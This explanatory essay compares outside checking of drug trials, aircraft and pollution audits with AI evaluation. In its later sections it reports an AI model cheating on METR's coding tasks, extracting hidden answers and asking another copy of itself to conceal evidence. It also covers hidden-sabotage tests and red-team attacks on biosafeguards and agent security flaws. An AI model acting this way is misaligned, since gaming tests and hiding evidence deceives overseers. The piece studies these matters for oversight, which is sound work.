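A tip can be more useful than any analysis because it may name the site, the people and the records, but it helps only if someone acts on it. Brook Jackson worked for Ventavia, a contract research company that ran three of the Pfizer trial's sites in Texas. In September 2020 she told the FDA that staff had falsified data and failed to follow up patients' side effects promptly. Ventavia dismissed her the same day. The BMJ published her account in 2021 and reported that the FDA had inspected nine of the trial's sites, none of them run by Ventavia.

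Ventavia denied the allegations. Even if all of them were true, the trial's main result would not have changed much, because Ventavia enrolled only about 1,000 of the roughly 44,000 participants. But the allegations did give the FDA a good reason to make one of its nine visits in Texas.

An inspector can confirm a tip by comparing test records with records from outside the test. At the Houston laboratory of Cetero, which analysed samples for drug companies, the FDA found about 1,900 cases in which the technician named in a record had not been on site at the time. It concluded that four years of the laboratory's studies might be worthless. About 100 drugs had reached the market based at least partly on those tests, according to Scientific American's *FDA Lets Drugs Approved on Fraudulent Research Stay on the Market*.

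### Checking that the tested part is the real one

Accurate test records are of little use if the company tested the wrong thing. A wing might pass its load test because the factory built that one wing with thicker metal. In aviation, a conformity inspection before the test checks that the item matches the design the company wants approved.

The company first inspects the item and signs a statement that it conforms to the drawings. An FAA inspector or a designee then checks its dimensions, materials, manufacturing processes and, where relevant, software version. They also check the test equipment, because a badly placed sensor can spoil a test result as easily as a badly made part can.

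Test articles often differ from the design in small ways. The inspector lists each difference, and an engineer decides whether it could affect the result. A missing seat cushion wouldn't affect a test of the landing gear, but a different grade of steel might. The company can correct the test article, show that the difference is harmless, or change the design to match what it tested. Richard Kucera's inspection of the GE9X engine showed that the list can run to 20 or 30 differences.

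### A log of every AI test

An AI evaluation should be easier to record than a rat study, since software can save every question and answer automatically. For each attempt, an inspector would need:

- the full prompt, including any hidden instructions, and the model's full output
- the exact checkpoint, the settings that control how it generates text, and any tools it could use
- the score, who or what gave it, and any later change to it, with the reason
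- a record of every crashed, repeated or discarded run, and who decided to discard it

The discarded runs need the most attention. Suppose a model completes a dangerous task in 8 of 100 runs. If the developer discards 20 runs because of "technical errors", and 6 of those were successes, it can report a rate of 2 in 80, or 2.5%, instead of 8%. Some of the errors may be real, but an inspector can judge that only by reading the discarded runs. Unpublished drug trials create the same problem on a larger scale.

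Digital records are also easy to delete without a trace. To guard against this, a developer can compute a digital fingerprint of each day's logs and deposit it with an outside body. The fingerprint is a short code that changes if anyone alters the files. It can't reveal a test that nobody logged, but an inspector could look for one by comparing the logs with the computing centre's own records of when the model was running, much as the FDA compared Cetero's records with who was on site.

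Each evaluation could have one named person responsible for it, like a study director, and staff who did not run the tests could compare the draft system card with the logs. They should also keep the drafts, so that an inspector can see a change from "slightly" dangerous to "does not appear" dangerous.

An inspector can check a random sample of transcripts instead of reading them all. If 1% of a very large set have the wrong score, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. A sample that size would probably miss a handful of altered transcripts among 100,000, so the inspector should also choose some deliberately, such as those with changed scores. Transcripts about weapons may be too dangerous to send out, but an inspector can read them at the developer's office.

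The European Union's AI Act already requires developers of general-purpose models to document how they tested a model and what they found, and to give this documentation to the EU's AI Office on request. A summary written for the office is less useful than the test logs. Inspections would also have to be more frequent than in the GLP system, because a developer that releases a model every six weeks would release 26 in the three years between German-style inspections.

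### Whether the tested model is the released one

AI developers have several times published or relied on results from a model that differed from the one they released. In April 2025, Meta entered an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, tuned to produce answers people liked, in LMArena, a public ranking based on users' votes. It took second place. The model Meta released came 32nd when LMArena tested it.

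OpenAI's o3 is a less clear case. In December 2024, an early version scored about 76% on ARC-AGI-1, a test of abstract puzzles. The version OpenAI released four months later scored 53% at a medium setting. ARC Prize, which runs the test, said OpenAI had confirmed that the two were different models. The early version had also used far more computing power, so the scores are not a fair comparison of the models alone.

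Neither of these tests was about safety, but the same thing can happen in safety testing. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had run some safety tests on earlier checkpoints instead of the final models. OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were "basically identical" to what it released. That may well have been right, but an aviation engineer would have to show it for each difference on the list.

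Testers may deliberately use a version that differs from the released model. For example, they may measure how much a model knows about weapons by testing a version that has not learned to refuse, since refusals would hide its knowledge. The result is some evidence of what the released model knows, but not of whether it would refuse. The developer should therefore state in the system card which version was used in each test.

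A fingerprint of the model file would largely show whether the released model is the one that was tested. The developer would compute it when the final tests begin, and an outside body would compare it with the fingerprint of the file on the servers at release. Users can't make this check themselves for most models, because they reach them over the internet and never see the file. If the developer compresses the model to make it cheaper to run, the fingerprint changes even though the model's behaviour may barely change. The developer would then have to list the compression as a difference and repeat some of the tests.

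The file is only part of what users get. Hidden instructions, filters and tools can change how the same model behaves, so the comparison has to cover these too, as a conformity inspection covers the test equipment.

An outsider without access to the file can roughly check whether the model changed between testing and release by putting the same questions to both versions. If one refuses 95% of 500 dangerous requests and the other 90%, the gap is about three times what chance would typically produce. With only 50 requests, the same gap would be about the size of typical random variation, so the outsider couldn't tell whether the model had changed. The outsider can repeat the check when the developer updates the model after release.

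## Checking the developer's results independently

Good records make it possible to check a developer's results, but someone outside the company still has to check them. They might spend an afternoon reading the developer's report or two years testing the product again. A longer check isn't always better, because different kinds of check catch different errors.

### A ladder of checks

The table lists five checks, roughly from the cheapest to the most expensive.

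| Check | What it costs | What it can catch | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the developer's report | Hours or days | Gaps, contradictions, and conclusions that go beyond the figures | Whatever the developer left out |
| Re-running the analysis on raw data | Days or weeks of expert time, and access to every record | Flattering choices about what to count, exclude or score | Invented records, and events nobody recorded |
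| Witnessing a test | Staff time at every test | A wrong set-up, hidden failures, improper help from the company | Flaws in the design of the test |
| Repeating a test | Up to what the developer spent on it | Lucky results and invented ones | The same flaws in the design |
| Designing a new test | Often the most, since the checker must learn the product well | Dangers the developer never looked for | Dangers the checker didn't think of either |

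Tests are much easier to repeat in some fields than in others. Repeating a large drug trial would take years and expose more patients to risk, so drug regulators mostly reanalyse the company's data. Aviation regulators can fly the same aircraft again, so they also witness and repeat tests. An AI test is often software that an outsider with access to the model can rerun in hours. AI checkers could therefore repeat developers' tests more often than drug or aviation regulators do.

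Auditors would still need people with the right expertise. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko reports that Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, argues that an audit team needs an expert for every role in the development team. Chiodo also thinks that an auditor with a million documents can get no more done than one with none, and that auditors should mainly have access to staff. That seems too strong, since some of the checks below depended on documents and data, but an auditor does need someone who can explain that material.

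### How drug regulators reanalyse a trial

A sponsor sends the FDA the records of each patient in its main trials, and the agency's statisticians use them to recalculate the results. They can then repeat the calculation under different assumptions, for example that patients who dropped out did badly if they were on the drug and well if they were in the control group. If the drug still appears to work, the result doesn't depend on favorable assumptions about the patients who dropped out.

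Craven reports that cancer researchers in Beijing compared published articles on three drugs with the FDA's reviews of the same data. The article on olaparib had not revealed that the drug might harm some patients. In the trial of sotorasib, a lung cancer drug, patients and doctors knew who was receiving which treatment, and more patients left one group than the other. The FDA found that the trial doctors' readings of scans favoured sotorasib, and that the company had prompted new readings of some scans, which changed the interim results. The published articles had mentioned the early dropouts but not the other problems. For ciltacabtagene autoleucel, a cell therapy for blood cancer, the FDA drew attention to early deaths that the articles had not made clear.

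The Beijing researchers see a pattern of trials that meet their main goal while the raw data reveal serious risks or flaws. Three drugs can't show how common this is, especially because the FDA had taken all three to its outside advisers. It does this with only 5% to 10% of new drugs, and is more likely to do it when something is in doubt.

The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses drugs for the European Union, has traditionally not done this kind of reanalysis. Its reviewers work from the company's detailed study reports, and if they question a result or a choice the company made, they rely on the company to run another analysis. In 2022 the agency began a pilot in which companies submit patient-level data with about ten applications, to find out whether the benefit justifies the extra work.

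#### A disputed trial that held up

Reanalysis can also vindicate a company. GlaxoSmithKline's RECORD trial compared its diabetes drug rosiglitazone with standard drugs in 4,447 patients and found no overall increase in deaths and hospital stays from heart disease. But other studies had suggested that rosiglitazone caused heart attacks, and patients and doctors in RECORD knew who was taking which drug, which could have influenced the events they reported. In 2010 an FDA reviewer went through individual case files and concluded that the trial's handling of many of them had favoured rosiglitazone.

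The FDA required the company to commission an independent re-examination from Duke University's clinical research institute. Duke's doctors judged the deaths, heart attacks and strokes again without knowing which drug each patient had taken. The risk of such an event was 0.93 times as high on rosiglitazone as on the other drugs in the original count, and 0.95 times as high in Duke's. Duke published its results, and the FDA eased its restrictions on the drug in 2013.

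The reviewer had good reason to be suspicious, but a list of questionable cases doesn't show how much they change the total. Duke had to recount all the cases to find that out. Its result was still uncertain. The margin of error ran from a 22% lower risk to a 17% higher one, and narrowing it would have required a larger trial, not just more careful counting. Duke also relied heavily on the original records, so it was unlikely to find a heart attack that nobody had written down.

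### What regulators tested before the 737 MAX flew again

After the two crashes, the FAA made every finding on the redesigned MCAS itself, delegating none to Boeing. The FAA (2020) reported spending more than 60,000 staff hours over 22 months, including about 50 hours of flight or simulator tests, while Boeing did more than 4,000 hours of tests. Even in this review, which the FAA called unprecedented, the agency did about one hour of tests for every 80 that Boeing did.

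Most of the effort went into reading and analysis, which proved productive. Boeing combined its separate safety analyses of the system into one document, so FAA staff no longer had to trace a fault through several. The review revealed a very unlikely computer failure that pilots would have had to correct promptly, and Boeing added a monitor to prevent it. The regulators' reviews also revealed stabilizer wiring that broke a separation rule, and Boeing had to reroute it in 12 areas of the aircraft.

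The FAA also took part in tests that Boeing ran. Four airline crews flew simulated failures. FAA specialists helped plan and run the sessions, and European and Canadian specialists observed. Boeing chose the scenarios and the FAA accepted them. Four crews is a small sample. If one crew in five would mishandle a particular failure, there is a 41% chance that all four would handle it correctly (0.8⁴).

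An observer's presence also doesn't guarantee a fair test. According to Newser, a Senate report accused Boeing of "inappropriately coaching" some FAA pilots during the recertification tests. If that is true, Boeing influenced the result of a test even though the FAA was present.

#### A circuit breaker that two regulators judged differently

On the crash flights, a faulty sensor set off the stick shaker, a device that rattles the control column to warn of a stall. Some foreign regulators suggested letting pilots silence a false warning by pulling a circuit breaker. The FAA rejected the idea after testing it with six of its own pilots, in 42 test cases and 15.5 hours of simulated flight. The pilots could not reach the breaker with their belts and harnesses properly fastened, and one had to leave his seat. In one case, pulling the wrong breaker silenced the warning but created other hazards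 that were hard to notice.

European regulators allowed pilots to silence the stick shaker by pulling its circuit breaker. EASA's *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021) explains that its simulator sessions had confirmed that the old procedure for unreliable airspeed gave crews too much to do, and that silencing the shaker would help. The FAA thought the noise was tolerable and pulling the breaker was dangerous, while EASA gave more weight to the workload. Two competent checkers may therefore disagree about which risk matters more, even though independent tests can establish facts such as whether a pilot can reach a switch.

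#### Where EASA corrected Boeing

EASA spent more than 20 months on its review and published its own conclusions. Its flights confirmed that the MAX needed MCAS to comply fully with the rules and that the aircraft stayed stable without it. In other areas its results differed from Boeing's:

- For the lowest height at which pilots may use the autopilot, Boeing had assumed that they would recognise a problem in half a second. EASA found the evidence insufficient and required a limit based on one second.
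- Boeing had not suitably tested how a sensor failure would affect certain high-precision approaches. EASA ran simulator tests, was not fully satisfied with the results, and banned the MAX from flying these approaches under its rules.
- When EASA's pilots flew combinations of failures in the simulator, some results differed from those in Boeing's documents, though EASA did not find an unsafe condition.

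EASA had to design a test to settle the question about high-precision approaches, because Boeing had no suitable test for it to witness. EASA also had more reason to examine the aircraft closely than it had before the crashes. Its director, Patrick Ky, said that a 2011 agreement with the US had gradually reduced EASA's involvement in aircraft the FAA approved, according to AIN's *EASA Clears Boeing 737 Max for Return to Service* (2021).

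Ky also said that EASA "did not rely on others" for its flight tests and simulator sessions. That is nearly right, but EASA relied partly on other regulators' tests for one failure because the pandemic had limited its access to Boeing's engineering simulator. It planned to finish that work after the MAX returned to service. A regulator that can keep an aircraft grounded may still need the developer's equipment to check it.

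### Government tests of AI safeguards

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are government bodies that test AI models by voluntary agreement with developers. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes their work on its products that summer.

From May to August 2025, UK AISI tried to defeat the safeguards meant to keep people from using OpenAI's models to do biological harm. OpenAI gave it prototype safeguards, versions of the models with some protections removed, and the reasoning of the AI monitors that look for misuse. OpenAI also switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. They met about once a week. UK AISI sent more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, and UK AISI attacked them again.

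CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for the user, and later tested the released version. It found two security flaws that it at first thought an attacker could not use because of other protections. It then found that combining them with another kind of attack worked about half the time and could give an intruder control of the systems the agent was using. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. A checker who had only read a list of known flaws might well have dismissed these two.

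UK AISI concluded that the safeguards were much stronger by the end. OpenAI reports that finding a general way round them now took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings, so a real attacker would probably be caught. This is good evidence that the safeguards improved but weaker evidence that they were strong enough. UK AISI had helped to improve them, so it was partly reviewing its own work.

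These tests had a different purpose from an FDA review. UK AISI describes its safeguard work as helping governments understand the risks and helping developers improve security. When the US institute signed its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, its parent agency, NIST, said the institute would suggest safety improvements. None of these aims requires telling the public whether a developer's safety claims are true. For the 2025 work, both UK AISI and NIST referred readers to the companies' own accounts. The institutes can also publish their own accounts. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* shows that they had issued a joint overview and a technical report on that earlier model.

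### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In June and early July 2025, Anthropic ran its own safety tests on four OpenAI models, and OpenAI tested two of Anthropic's that summer. The models were already public, so neither company was checking a release decision. Each used the other's standard developer API, with some external safety filters relaxed. Both published their findings in August.

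In *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic–OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) judged that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini behaved as well as Anthropic's own models or better. They were more worried about GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which often went along with clearly harmful requests in simulated settings. OpenAI (2025) said that the good results for its reasoning models matched its earlier findings, and that the weaknesses were mostly in areas it was already working on.

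A competitor has the skill to run such tests and no stake in making the product look good. It might have a reason to be harsh, but it might also be lenient if the developer is testing the competitor's models at the same time. Anthropic's published results don't look like an attempt to embarrass its rival, since Anthropic rated some of the rival's models above its own.

Anthropic's inexperience with OpenAI's models caused more obvious problems. It used software built for its own models, which is almost certainly why GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors in using tools in about 6% of all transcripts. In a test of whether models could carry out hidden sabotage, Anthropic's models succeeded far more often than OpenAI's. Bowman and colleagues attribute most of the gap to their set-up, which did not preserve the models' private reasoning between steps. A reader who saw only the scores might have concluded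 that OpenAI's models were much safer in this respect.

Anthropic also had no access to that private reasoning, so it could not run some of its tests. It left out o3-pro, OpenAI's flagship reasoning model, because the model did not work with Anthropic's tools.

OpenAI had trouble with automatic grading. In one test of resistance to manipulation, Anthropic's models appeared to do worse than o3, but they scored about the same once OpenAI accounted for the grader's errors. Some of OpenAI's other tests replayed conversations that people had written to exploit weaknesses in OpenAI's own models, so a different model might pass those tests and still have weaknesses they don't cover.

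The two companies exchanged results before publishing, which gave each a chance to point out misunderstandings. Anthropic found the exercise useful but expects such joint projects to remain a small part of its testing, because they take a lot of organising. It suggests that developers publish their tests so that others can run them.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and the scoring of cheats

The nonprofit METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. It estimated the model's "time horizon", which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a person. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that METR gave the model more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

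The model often cheated by exploiting faults in the test environment or using forbidden methods. For example, it extracted hidden information about the expected answer. METR (2026) detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. METR's estimate therefore depended on how it scored those attempts.

| How METR scored cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% range |
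|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at tasks of a certain length, with 40 honest successes, 30 cheats and 30 failures. Its success rate is 40% if cheats count as failures, 70% if they count as successes and 57% if the checker leaves them out (40 of 70). The model's estimated time horizon is below that length by the first method and above it by the other two. When a model succeeds on most of the longest tasks, the checker also has to guess how it would do on longer ones, so tasks lasting up to a day can produce an estimate of 270 hours.

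None of the three methods is obviously right. Counting cheats as failures measures what the model can do within the rules, but may understate its ability, since it might have been able to solve those tasks without cheating. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving them out can bias the result, much as ignoring patients who drop out of a drug trial can. If the model cheats mostly on tasks it can't solve, the remaining tasks make it look better than it is. In METR's case, leaving them out also removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks.

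If OpenAI had run the test and published any one of these figures, a reader could not have known how much the figure depended on the scoring. An outsider with only a table of passes and failures could not have known either, because a successful cheat looks like a pass. A checker needs the full transcripts, including the model's reasoning where possible, to find the cheats. METR had access to the model's unedited reasoning, the final checkpoint and a version of the model without some of its safeguards.

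#### What METR could and could not confirm

METR did not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. Based on the general trend in AI progress and other test scores that OpenAI had supplied, it still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research and did not meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. This conclusion seems reasonable, since nothing else suggested a sudden leap in ability. However, it is not a fully independent confirmation, because METR relied partly on OpenAI's evidence to agree with a conclusion that favoured OpenAI.

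OpenAI also told METR about incidents in which the model had misbehaved inside the company, including attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had noticed and reported these incidents, because monitoring that catches them would probably catch worse behaviour too. METR added that it might worry more if future models misbehaved much less, since they could have learned to hide their misbehaviour.

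This argument makes it hard to count any result as plainly good news. A developer could make the evidence clearer by planting examples of misbehaviour in its logs and letting an outsider count how many its monitors catch. If the monitors caught nearly all of them, a fall in real incidents would be more convincing, although the planted examples might be easier to spot than a capable model's own attempts. METR says that ordinary tests before release cannot rule out hidden misbehaviour, because ruling it out requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

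METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. METR understood informally that they would check only for confidential information, and says it changed no conclusions at their request. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat its evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

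### Making the most of a short check

An outside checker can't spend 22 months on a model when a newer one will replace it within weeks, so the order of the checks matters. The checker should start with the developer's transcripts and recalculate each serious finding under every reasonable scoring rule. If the model stays below a danger threshold under all of them, the checker can stop examining the scoring. If the result depends on the rule, as it did for GPT-5.6 Sol, the checker should read the disputed attempts before running any new tests.

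Independent testers should spend most of their remaining time on new tests of the findings where a mistake could do great harm, such as the finding on biological weapons. Repeating the developer's own tests is useful when those tests included few attempts or produced a surprising result. Otherwise, repeating them will mostly reproduce their flaws, and a model that recognises a test may behave just as it did the first time.

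A checker can do much of its preparation before the model exists by building its tests and trying them on the developer's previous model. This would probably have exposed the problems Anthropic had with OpenAI's tools. Continuous work like UK AISI's also gives the checker time to learn how the safeguards operate. If some of the checker's staff help fix the safeguards, colleagues who weren't involved in the fixes should give the final verdict.

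The checker's report should state, for each finding, whether the checker confirmed it, corrected it or took it from the developer. EASA came close to this when it disclosed that it had not fully tested one failure itself. Otherwise, readers may assume that the checker verified every claim in a system card when it had time to test only two or three.

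## Choosing, paying and giving access to outside testers

An outside checker is only useful if it can report bad news without harming its own business. If the developer chooses the checker, pays it and decides what it may see, the checker has some of the same reasons as an employee to reach the verdict the developer wants. An experiment on pollution audits in India measured how badly this can distort results, and how much of the distortion better rules can remove.

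### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required a yearly environmental audit of factories that could pollute heavily. An auditor visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures the pollution in the factory's smoke and wastewater, and reports to the factory and the state regulator. The factory chooses and pays the auditor.

Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for a false report. Despite these rules, the regulator, the auditors and the factories all agreed that the reports were unreliable. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common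 kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all their measurements.

#### What the researchers changed

Working with the regulator, the researchers took 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly put about half of them under new rules for the 2009 and 2010 audits. The rest kept the old rules. There were four changes:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
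- Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool, which covered the cost of the work and left a small profit.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to measure a random 20% of the readings again, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers call these visits "backchecks".
- In 2010 only, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the backchecks. The more accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

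The colleges were certified for a different class of plant, so they had no business to gain from these factories. Each visit had a 20% chance of a backcheck. If the colleges chose each visit independently, an auditor who invented the readings at ten factories would have about an 89% chance of at least one backcheck (1 − 0.8¹⁰).

#### What happened to the reports and the pollution

Late in the second year, the colleges also visited a sample of factories under the old rules, whose auditors did not know the colleges might visit. In 29% of cases, these auditors had reported pollution within the legal limit when it was above it. Many of the false readings were just under the limit, where they would attract less attention than a suspiciously low reading or an accurate one above the limit.

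Under the new rules, false passes were 23 percentage points less common, a cut of about 80%. Some auditing firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and Duflo and colleagues found that the same firm reported more truthfully when the factory neither chose nor paid it. This suggests that the old system did not simply attract dishonest people.

A separate survey about six months after the last audits found that average pollution had also fallen at the factories under the new rules, by 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much the readings vary). Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories. They had the most to lose from an accurate report, because the regulator reserves its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for readings far above the limit.

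#### Which change deserves the credit

Every factory under the new rules got all the changes together, so the experiment can't show which of them made reports more truthful or lowered pollution. Duflo and colleagues have some evidence that the accuracy bonus improved reporting in the second year, but it is weaker because it does not come from random assignment.

Higher fees alone probably did not stop auditors from inventing readings. The researchers estimate that taking and analysing the samples cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more than skipping the work, while the new fee was only 21,000 rupees higher than the old price. An auditor could also have taken the higher fee and kept inventing readings.

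Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. Without backchecks, a factory could still bribe the auditor it was assigned. Without random assignment, a reputation for leniency would still win an auditor more business, despite some risk of a backcheck. If the fee did not cover the work, an honest auditor would lose money. The argument is convincing, but nobody tested the changes separately, so a regulator that copies only the flat fee has no reason to expect an 80% improvement.

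The fall in pollution also depended on the regulator acting on the reports it received. Better reports about AI models would inform readers better, but might not change what developers do unless someone can penalize them for bad results.

### Taking drug trials away from the sponsor

Rodwin proposes a more drastic change for medicine: drug sponsors would lose all influence over the design and conduct of the clinical trials they submit for approval. He does not think hiring contract researchers would be enough, and cites a legal study which found that companies often use confidentiality clauses to stop researchers from discussing the results, even in private. Independent testing is an old idea, and Rodwin blames the industry's opposition for its neglect over more than half a century.

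His proposal has to go further than the Gujarat experiment. Pollution auditors follow a standard procedure, so it may be enough to make sure they follow it honestly. In a drug trial, someone also has to choose the patients, the dose, the comparison and the measure of success.

There are three serious objections to independent trials.

**Cost.** Sponsors could still pay for the trials through a common pool, like the one that paid the auditors in Gujarat. Controlling the spending would be harder, because an independent body spending a company's money has much less reason to avoid waste than a company paying for its own trial. A fixed price for each type of trial would help, but it would have to be set at the right level.

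The sponsor knows its drug better than anyone else, and an outsider who picked the wrong dose could make a good drug fail. This is a good reason to consult the sponsor, but a weaker reason to leave it in charge of the trial. Much of the expertise is already outside the company, since sponsors sometimes hire specialists to design as well as run their trials. The independent body could ask the sponsor for written advice and publish its reasons for rejecting any of it.

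**Delay** seems to me the strongest of the three objections. Choosing a research team and agreeing on a design would take time, and patients who need the drug would have to wait. One compromise would be to let sponsors run the early trials and have the independent body run only the main trial. That body could start designing the main trial during the early trials.

Expertise and cost look like smaller problems for AI than for drugs, since outsiders can often rerun an AI test in hours. Delay is a bigger problem, because a model could be replaced before a three-month selection process ends. Any independent body would have to appoint its testers in advance and assign them to each new model.

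### What AI companies promised in September 2026

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring in embedded evaluators, outside testers who work inside the company with access to some of its internal systems and staff. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters investigation carried by The Indian Express, reports that Amodei wanted evaluators to be able to publish key findings "without editorial control" and that OpenAI promised them "editorial independence".

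The White House accord that six companies signed later that month also calls for independent assessment, but RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки* reports that it gives no clear instructions on how to carry this out. A company could therefore keep its promise by hiring a tester it likes and restricting what the tester sees. The accord seems to have had some effect, since OpenAI cited it when announcing its own assessors in November.

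#### The evaluators' five conditions

On September 18, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations published an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They want every developer of the most capable models to accept at least five conditions:

- **Independence.** The developer does not own or govern the evaluator, has no other significant business with it, and does not make any payment depend on the findings. The evaluator keeps full editorial control.
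- **Several evaluators.** The developer brings in organisations with different expertise and lets them say where they disagree with each other or with its staff.
- **Openness.** Evaluators publish their methods, their findings and the terms of their access, and can speak directly to the company's board. The developer can redact only for a limited time and for narrow reasons, such as security or privacy.
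- **Protection from retaliation.** This includes protection from lawsuits, and funding that will continue after an unflattering report.
- **Access.** Evaluators get what the developer's own senior staff would have for the same work, including candid one-to-one conversations with colleagues.

The letter also recommends AEF-1, a standard set of terms for evaluations, which METR, SecureBio and Transluce had already begun to adopt. A shared standard could put evaluators in a much stronger position in negotiations. If one evaluator insists on the right to publish, a developer can turn to another that doesn't, much as a factory in Gujarat could look for a lenient auditor. The developer has less to gain from looking elsewhere when all the competent evaluators insist on the same terms.

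Some of the signatories run evaluation organisations and would benefit from secure funding and better access, but that doesn't make the conditions unreasonable. A bigger weakness is that the developer would still choose its evaluators instead of having them assigned at random, and nobody would have to backcheck their work. Having several evaluators makes up for this only if some of them examine the same question.

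### The argument over trade secrets

Writing the pledges into a contract was harder than making them. Reuters reported that, as late as October 5, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Its two unnamed sources, who were familiar with the talks, said the companies feared that evaluators would pass secrets to rivals. Ideas under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

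Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators known to the company would control their own methods and conclusions. It kept the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it only wanted confidential information removed from reports, not approval over their full text, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

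The fear of leaks is reasonable, because evaluators work for several competitors and a few details about how one company trains its models could be very valuable to the others. But a reader may need the same details to judge the risk. Under most contracts so far, the developer has decided whether to keep them confidential.

OpenAI's older agreements with outside testers required them to get written approval before publishing anything, according to excerpts in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). Confidential information included the outputs of unreleased models, the tester's own work and the terms of the agreement. OpenAI says that it reviews publications for confidentiality and accuracy, but a tester under those terms would still need permission to tell readers what information it had agreed to withhold.

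The report on the Hugging Face break-in shows that such influence doesn't depend on money. METR took no payment from OpenAI for that investigation, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. Yet RBC-Ukraine, citing Reuters, reports that OpenAI changed the structure, tone and emphasis of the final report and removed non-public information. The researchers said the main conclusions stayed the same. That is only partly reassuring, because many readers take in a report's tone more readily than its details.

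### Three agreements compared

From July 21 to August 11, 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to OpenAI to try out embedded evaluation. The two researchers examined the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they had an escort on site and used OpenAI devices that never left the premises. They found several weaknesses, which OpenAI says it has fixed in the safeguards it uses in production. METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes when they published their summary in October.

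Under a broader arrangement that Anthropic announced on October 15, six METR employees now have desks, company hardware and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with a colleague. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, METR withholds the team's work from the rest of its staff, including researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects.

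OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on November 16. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describe their tasks:

- Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, will examine whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company and whether its safeguards would notice. It has a team of six for four months.
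- Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some of them.
- METR will look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. It also has a preliminary agreement to test OpenAI's monitoring again.
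- Transluce will look for gaps in the tests OpenAI uses to check its models' behaviour after training.

The table compares the three agreements whose terms are best known.

| | METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July | METR at Anthropic, October | Apollo at OpenAI, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | One monitoring system | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Four claims about whether models undermine OpenAI |
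| Access | Internal code and documents | Close to that of Anthropic's risk assessors, but no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring systems |
| Staff contact | Some technical staff | Staff encouraged to share information | Pre-approved staff; OpenAI must be included before others have substantive talks |
| Publication | Broad summary only; OpenAI got the full 61 pages | No approval needed | Two reports |
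| Redaction | OpenAI could redact, and the testers could not independently disclose it | Narrow categories fixed in advance; METR can object in public | Confidential material, including evidence; Apollo can explain the effect |
| Payment | METR says it takes none for evaluations | METR says it takes none for evaluations | OpenAI offers assessors payment that never depends on results |

The terms improved between July and October. Readers of the July summary had no way to know how much was missing. Under the October terms, Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, and METR can tell the public if it thinks a redaction goes too far.

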